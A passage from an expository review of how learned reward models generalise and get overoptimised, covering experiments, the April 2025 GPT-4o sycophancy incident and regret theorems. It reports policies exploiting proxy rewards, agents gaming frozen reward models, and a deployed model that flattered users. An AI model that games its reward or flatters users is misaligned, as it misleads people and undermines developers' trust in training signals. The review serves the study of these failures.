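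In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull should be drawn in a network's learned representation, after removing redundant dimensions. He took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and trained a second network to compress and restore them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test pictures fell inside the hull. Closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did. On this account, good classifiers succeed because they represent new pictures as close to familiar ones.

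Balestriero and colleagues' objection shows that networks do not always fail when they extrapolate in the sense of leaving the convex hull of their training data. It does not show that networks succeed outside the support of the training distribution, because the test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures. Closeness in a learned representation does not guarantee a correct reward either. If a reward model's representation records length but not correctness, a long wrong answer is close to the long correct ones.

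### Two reward models from the same data

A language model's representation of text can supply what the comparisons lack, namely a notion of which new answers resemble which old ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how much depends on the way a reward model uses it. They compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit kind computes a weighted sum of the hidden representation $h$, the list of numbers that the language model produces for the whole prompt and answer. The implicit kind, which Direct Preference Optimization uses, has no separate output for the reward. Its score is

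$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

so an answer scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was for the reference model.

Suppose training adjusts only the last layer. After one small step on a comparison, an explicit model's score for a new answer changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}).$$

An explicit model's reward for a new answer rises if the answer's representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's, even if the new answer shares no words with either. An implicit model's update also depends on which tokens the answers share. In the simplest case, each answer is one token. The loss then depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and each step changes only those two tokens' weights. The weights of tokens that never appear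 in training don't change, so two such tokens always have equal rewards, and the model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%. Trained on the same data, an explicit model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if the representations are well organised.

Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights and used ordinary answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four ways of agreeing as the chosen answers and four ways of disagreeing as the rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than chance. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning, because probability is divided among the phrases that could appear at the same place in the text.

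On real preference data, the differences were smaller and did not all favour the explicit models. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons (UltraFeedback) or on mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly. For the models trained on chat, the rewording tests used answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new-domain tests used mathematics and code.

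| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New domains | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New domains | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the last row, both kinds of model had learned to judge mathematics almost perfectly but did little better than chance on chat and code. The two mathematics models were also indistinguishable on held-out data from the training distribution but differed by 47 points on another set of mathematics problems, so held-out accuracy could not have shown which would do better there. The implicit models' advantage in the third row remains unexplained, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work.

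One experiment ruled out a popular explanation for the implicit models' weakness, that they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, even though the implicit models could not produce a single correct route.

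### Tests on new domains, 2025 and 2026

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that existing reward models, especially those that output only a score, generalise poorly. It reports an experiment in which replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%.

Newer reward models write out a judgement or consult other material before scoring an answer. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a reward model to retrieve evidence before judging long answers. With only 27,000 training examples, it clearly beat two rival models on benchmarks from outside its training data. *RM-OPD* (2026) combined specialist judges from three domains into one model and tested it on ordinary chat. The combined model ranked 60.98% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.43% for the base model and 58.14% for a model trained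 with reinforcement learning on all three domains together. On pairs of creative texts, the jointly trained model did better than the combined one, with 67.72% against 64.96%. The combined model's gain on chat is small, and accuracy near 60% leaves many wrong rankings for a policy to exploit.

*MemReward* (2026) got closer to a solution by linking each new question to similar ones with known rewards and using them to predict its reward. On three held-out benchmarks, a policy trained on these predictions and 20% of the true labels averaged 62.81, which was 0.75 points below a policy trained only on true rewards. This gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. But the method depends on finding similar questions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks that have none.

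In robotics, *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared rewards on a successful run in an unfamiliar scene. A reward computed by rule from the simulator's physical state still worked, as did one from a world model, a network trained on a lot of data to predict what happens next. A separately trained reward network, whose training data did not include the scene, did worst. Only the policy trained with the world model completed the task in new scenes. The policy trained on the rule-based reward failed there, even though that reward remained correct.

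Some benchmarks change the preference as well as the input. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases in which different users want different things from an answer. The best model picked the right answer from several candidates 49.27% of the time. A reward model that learned one shared preference can fail such a test without extrapolating, because the function it approximates is wrong for some users.

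All these tests depend on which inputs their designers thought to include. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search a large pool of prompts for those on which two reward models disagree most, then have a judge decide which model is right. They found systematic failures this way. If two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one must be wrong, so the search finds errors without needing labels in advance, though it cannot find errors that both models share.

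## Reward models under optimisation, 2017 to 2025

Researchers chose the inputs in the tests described so far, but when a policy trains on a reward model, the policy's behaviour determines the inputs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, so the newest clips showed the agent's current behaviour. As a check, they also trained agents on comparisons gathered only at the start, and these agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and returned the ball in the same pattern endlessly. They blame the shift in what the agent encounters as it learns, because early comparisons capture only part of the true reward and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour.

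### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games, using human demonstrations and comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons, preferring the clip that earned more points. The agent never saw the game score, so it could serve as the true reward. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training.

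They then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the reward model's score rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

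These reward models were good by ordinary standards. Ibarz and colleagues found that the models fitted the comparisons well and that, in most games, the learned reward tracked the true reward reasonably closely on play by the agent trained alongside it. But an agent trained from scratch may encounter different situations, and it can go wrong if the reward model overrates even one behaviour.

### Why labelling during training helps

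When labelling continues, an exploit that becomes common in the agent's play also appears in the clips sent for comparison. The annotator prefers the other clip, and the next version of the reward model scores the exploit lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued labelling, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

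In the answer-length example, the policy optimised against the ten-piece network writes six-page answers. Suppose someone grades one of these answers at $-12$ and we refit the network, joining the known points with straight lines. The network's score now falls from 3 at one page to $-12$ at six, so the policy returns to one-page answers and its regret drops from 16 to 1. One label is enough because the policy had chosen the length whose score the network overestimated most.

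Underestimates are harder to correct. The refitted network predicts a reward of 0 for a two-page answer, when the true reward is 4. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring length will never write one, so none gets graded. A policy with some randomness will sometimes write 1.2 pages, for which the network predicts 2.4 and the true reward is 3.36. That grade shows that slightly longer answers are worth trying.

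Choosing the most useful clips to label proved difficult. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and requested labels for the clips on which the models disagreed most, but this worsened performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over picking clips at random.

Labelling also corrects the model only towards what the labeller prefers. When people replaced the program as labellers, they tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They meant to encourage the agent, but their labels created high-reward spots where agents got stuck repeating the same behaviour.

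### A reward model in place of people

Language model answers have no built-in score like an Atari game's, so measuring their true reward at every stage of training would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this the "gold" model and defined its score as the true reward in the experiment.

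For each pair of answers, Gao and colleagues labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

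They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means the improvement erodes sooner. Both curves are empirical fits with no derivation, and the second cannot be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

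Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Best-of-$n$ rarely gets that far, because its KL divergence is only $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 for $n$ of about 1,400 and is still 1.16 at $n=60{,}000$. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, since each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. It also needed far more KL divergence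 to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when optimisation was measured by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before declining.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. One example used a proxy with 12 million parameters to score answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of $-0.34$. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

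Could the decline simply be noise in the proxy? Suppose the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold score is then

$$\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues think a fall happens mostly because the policy leaves the distribution on which the proxy was trained, and they give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may score longer answers higher everywhere. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people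 would have preferred short ones.

The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. Increasing it made the policy stop at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Penalised policies had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak gold score, but developers still have to find where that peak is.

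A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they thought the pattern might break for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

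### Were the proxies too small?

The gold model that defined the true reward in this experiment was a neural network with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. We therefore know, without a universal approximation theorem, that some network of this kind computes the true reward exactly. The labels contained no human mistakes, disagreements or preference cycles. Optimisation still drove the gold score down, so the claim that neural networks can't represent what we want is a weak explanation for overoptimisation.

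The proxies were smaller than the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this was partly deliberate, because the larger gold model stood in for human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the peak gold score rose.

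But a larger pretrained model also tends to learn more from the same comparisons, so this trend mixes approximation error with estimation error. Holding the size fixed separates them better. At 12 million parameters, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although extra data cannot expand what a network can represent. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

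So at least some of the error came from limited data. It is impossible to tell how much came from limited size, because the largest proxy was half as big as the gold model. A proxy with the gold model's size and architecture would have had zero approximation error, so any remaining overoptimisation would have come from data and training. The Atari experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because the same reward network, with the same weights, worked for one agent and failed for the next.

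### Newer measurements

Curves of the same shape have since appeared outside the GPT-3 models of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which have no separate reward model. Judged by GPT-4, policies trained with these methods also improved and then got worse. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

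Repeated labelling helps language models too. Gao and colleagues had estimated from their formula that a policy covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each and unchanged coefficients, gains $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ in gold score over a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, but going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated labelling in simulation, again with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared.

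In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the achievable gold score depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the best gold score that best-of-$N$ could reach, with $N$ up to 8,192. This score was roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Such slow growth is to be expected, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean.

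This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, and another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well at 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. A law proportional to $M$ had an $R^2$ of only 0.571. The pattern held when random choices flipped a third of the labels. However, all these comparisons came from the initial policy, and Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected its answers rather than training it, so the result doesn't cover labels collected during training.

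Better accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reliably give a better policy either. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), two reward models scored 68.7 and 59.9 on the benchmark, but policies trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 59.8 and 59.6 on downstream tasks. Some reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ but did worse under PPO. One would expect this if PPO takes the policy further from familiar answers.

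Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that more accurate reward models can produce worse policies. Their reward models, or judges, read two stories and write a verdict on which is better, either after reasoning at length or immediately. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with it more often on stories written by people. Yet when the judges labelled new pairs of stories generated by a policy during training, the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold model.

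The same reversal appeared within a single training run. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. Fresh comparisons from a frozen judge evidently cannot replace fresh comparisons from the source of the true reward. With one of the reasoning judges, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with an untrained judge reached at the same point.

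Two other results complicate the earlier findings. Making the judge larger kept helping even when it was already bigger than the policy. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the initial policy raised the gold rating from a peak of 357 with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest. In these fairly short runs, a strong penalty lowered the gold rating more than overoptimisation did.

The gold model's scores may also be unreliable here. It was trained on human stories but judged machine-written ones, so it was extrapolating too. In one of the winning match-ups, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues used a different large model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The two kinds of judge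 also trained with different methods, so the reversal may have little to do with reasoning.

Current reward models can still be badly wrong on text that is very unlike ordinary writing. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that one of them scored some nonsense text well above reference answers written by GPT-5.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Gao and colleagues use a gold model to define the true reward. They note that their experiment therefore leaves out another problem, the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. That difference mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

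OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for the sycophantic update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included other changes, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, while the clicks probably favoured agreeable answers.

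Changing only the weights on two reward signals can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer gets 5 from the primary signal and 2 from clicks, and the flattering answer gets 3 from each. With equal weights, the honest answer wins by 7 to 6. If clicks count three times as much, the same scores put the flattering answer ahead by 12 to 11.

On the published evidence, the problem was mainly a wrong signal. The clicks came from real users reacting to real answers. OpenAI also tried the new model on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. If the reward model had failed to extrapolate, users would have disapproved of the new model's more agreeable answers, but they apparently approved of them. A reward model that predicted every click perfectly would have had the same fault, so neither a larger network nor more clicks would have removed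 it.

Extrapolation may still have contributed. Training could have made answers more flattering than those in earlier data, and the primary signal may have become less reliable for such answers. OpenAI has published no reward curves from the training run and no tests that remove each change in turn, and it describes its diagnosis as an early assessment.

The checks before release had a similar gap. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user tests, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels about one answer just after reading it, so the data contained nothing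 about how months of flattery affected that person.

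## Theorems on maximising an imperfect reward, 2020 to 2026

The proxies behind the falling gold scores and the failed Atari agents were fairly accurate on their training data. Theorems can specify how much accuracy would have been enough. The simplest is the earlier bound for uniform error, which guarantees a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ if the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every answer any policy could give.

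Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, and write $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for their averages over the answers of a policy $\pi$. The best policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, and training produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat J$. For policies that give a range of answers, the regret splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]}_{\le\,\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\le\,\varepsilon}\le 2\varepsilon.$$

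The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest proxy reward of any policy. The bound cannot be made smaller. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an answer with a true reward of 0.6 may have a proxy reward of 0.5, while one with a true reward of 0.41 has a proxy reward of 0.51. Choosing the second loses 0.19 of true reward.

In many tasks the system collects a reward at each of many steps. Engineers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The error in the total is then at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the regret is 2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so the regret is still at most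 2% of the range.

### From the largest error to the average error

A universal approximation theorem shows that some network satisfies the condition for this bound. But a test on held-out data measures only an average error, so the bound needs a factor that converts this average into the error used in its condition.

Let $D$ be the distribution of the training answers and $\delta$ the average of $|\hat r-r|$ under $D$. For any policy $\pi$,

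$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r-r|=\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,|\hat r-r|\right]\le C_\pi\,\delta,\qquad C_\pi=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}.$$

The coverage factor $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the policy $\pi$ to its probability in the data. Substituting this into the three brackets bounds the regret by $(C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})\,\delta$. If either policy can give an answer that has probability zero in the data, its coverage factor is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

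A finite coverage factor can be just as unhelpful. Suppose a region of answers has probability one in a million under the data. Answers there are worth 0, but the proxy scores them 1. It scores all other answers correctly, and the best of those is worth just under 1. The proxy's average error is 0.000001. A sample of 100,000 answers misses the region with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.90, so even a large test would probably not detect the error. A policy that maximises the proxy always answers from the region, and its regret is just under 1, the worst possible. Its coverage factor is a million, so the formula gives $10^6\times10^{-6}=1$, almost exactly the actual loss.

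Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a bound of this kind for reward models trained on comparisons. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so the proof uses pairs of answers, one from the best policy and one from the trained policy. If neither policy makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as it is in the data, such a pair is at most $C^2$ times as likely as in the data. The mean squared error in score differences then grows by a factor of at most $C^2$, and the root-mean-square error by at most $C$. Their bound on regret is therefore of the order of $C$ times the root-mean-square error on the data. In the rare-region example this is a million times 0.001, or about 1,000, which does not restrict regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

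A KL penalty limits the coverage factor if the scores are bounded. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy, which weights answers by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$. With $R=1$, this limit is 7.4 for $\beta=1$ but 485 million for $\beta=0.1$. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage factor. A policy that answers from the rare region 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the data, has a KL divergence of 0.08 but a coverage factor of 10,000. Song and colleagues conclude that the error can grow exponentially from the reference policy to the trained one, even if the KL divergence is bounded.

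Direct Preference Optimization needs stronger coverage because it fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons and never samples the policy's own answers. In Song and colleagues' example, there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. The implicit reward is too low by $s$ for both, so training multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-s/\beta}$. The remaining probability goes to the third answer, which is absent from the data. With $s=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, that answer gets 9.5% of the probability. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity, although the loss in true reward is at most 9.5% of the reward's range.

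The proposed remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own answers, which need no labels. HyPO cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the resulting summaries better than the reference summaries 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the original method.

### Safe and unsafe training data

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. Both results can hold because the order of the quantifiers differs, as it did for universal approximation. How low the error must be depends on the data distribution, and no single level is low enough for all of them.

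Fluri and colleagues set one tolerance for a reward model's average error and another for a policy's regret. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model within the error tolerance, every policy optimal for that model stays within the regret tolerance. A single reward model that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would never produce it.

With only two possible answers, one can work out the safe distributions by hand. Let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0, and let the error tolerance be 0.1. A policy can end up choosing B only if the reward model scores B at least as high as A, which requires errors that add up to at least 1. The average error is lowest when an error of exactly 1 falls on the rarer answer, and it then equals that answer's share of the data. The data are therefore safe if A and B each make up more than 10% of them, and unsafe otherwise.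 Fluri and colleagues show that a set of linear inequalities also separates the safe distributions from the unsafe ones in larger problems, but computing the inequalities requires the true reward, so engineers can't use them to check a real dataset.

The positive theorem covers every distribution that gives some probability to everything the policy could do. An average error of $\delta$ allows an error of $\delta/q$ on an answer with probability $q$, so the required accuracy depends on the rarest answer. Fluri and colleagues prove that their threshold is tight up to a constant factor. The required accuracy is unattainable in practice for language. The $10^{5000}$ possible texts in the earlier example share a total probability of 1, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-5000}$, and the average error would have to be of that order.

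For a fixed tolerance, the data are unsafe whenever some bad policy gives only answers that are rare in the data. A reward model can then score those answers very highly while being accurate on all others, as in the rare-region example. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many languages and styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of some of these styles and languages.

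Collecting different data may not help, because if a reward model can go wrong in enough separate ways, no data distribution protects against all of them. If there are 1,000 such styles with no answers in common, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of any dataset. A reward model can then be wrong by 1 on every answer in that style and still have an average error of at most 0.001.

Regularisation raises the size of the error that is needed, but only slowly. Take a harmful answer that the reference model gives once in a million times, and suppose all other answers have equal scores. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty to give the harmful answer 99% of the time, its score must be higher than the others by

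$$\beta\log\!\left(99\times10^{6}\right)\approx 18.4\,\beta.$$

With $\beta=1$ this takes an error of at least 18.4 points, which adds only about 0.00002 to the average error. The reward model would also predict nearly all preferences correctly, since only about two in a million comparisons would include the answer. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reference model can give every answer, and for each prompt there is a bad answer that it gives rarely enough, comparisons between its answers are unsafe training data even with a KL penalty.

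Limiting the scores would prevent this particular failure. If they had to lie between 0 and 1, the policy with $\beta=1$ could multiply the odds of the harmful answer by at most about 2.7, which would keep those odds below three in a million. The same limit would apply to an excellent answer that the reference model rarely gives.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere. Their proofs treat training as a black box and do not give the probability that it will produce the harmful reward model. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between error and regret may explain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), but do not test this. They describe the theorems as weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

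### Extreme errors under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy with no upper limit, $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. They ask how often the reference model's answers have extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls like $x^{-3}$, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

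If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above it to $c/t$, without otherwise changing their relative frequencies. These answers now contribute at least $t\times c/t=c$ to the average score. If $\bar F(t)$ was their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

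$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a power law, the logarithm grows far more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows like $t$, and the divergence approaches $c$, which is 10 in the table.

| Threshold $t$ | Policy's chance of exceeding it | KL divergence if $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
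| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time and gets its extra proxy reward from the remaining 0.001%. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference model's, so the high proxy score comes almost entirely from errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means that the optimisation achieves nothing, and the policy need not become worse than the reference model.

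These policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy could then keep raising its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme, and offset the KL divergence this adds by making its ordinary answers somewhat worse.

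The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. For normal distributions, the optimal policy under the penalty raises the average true reward by $\operatorname{Var}(V)/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version, and find the same contrast between heavy and light tails when one instead selects answers whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold.

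Independence between the error and the true reward $V$ is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact unless $V$ lies between $-1$ and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected answers tends to 0, but it actually tends to 1, because within that interval a higher $V$ makes a very high proxy score much more likely. Either way, harder selection stops helping, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each value of $V$.

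Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. If a policy produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 and its average score would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's, which makes the sequence a very poor exploit.

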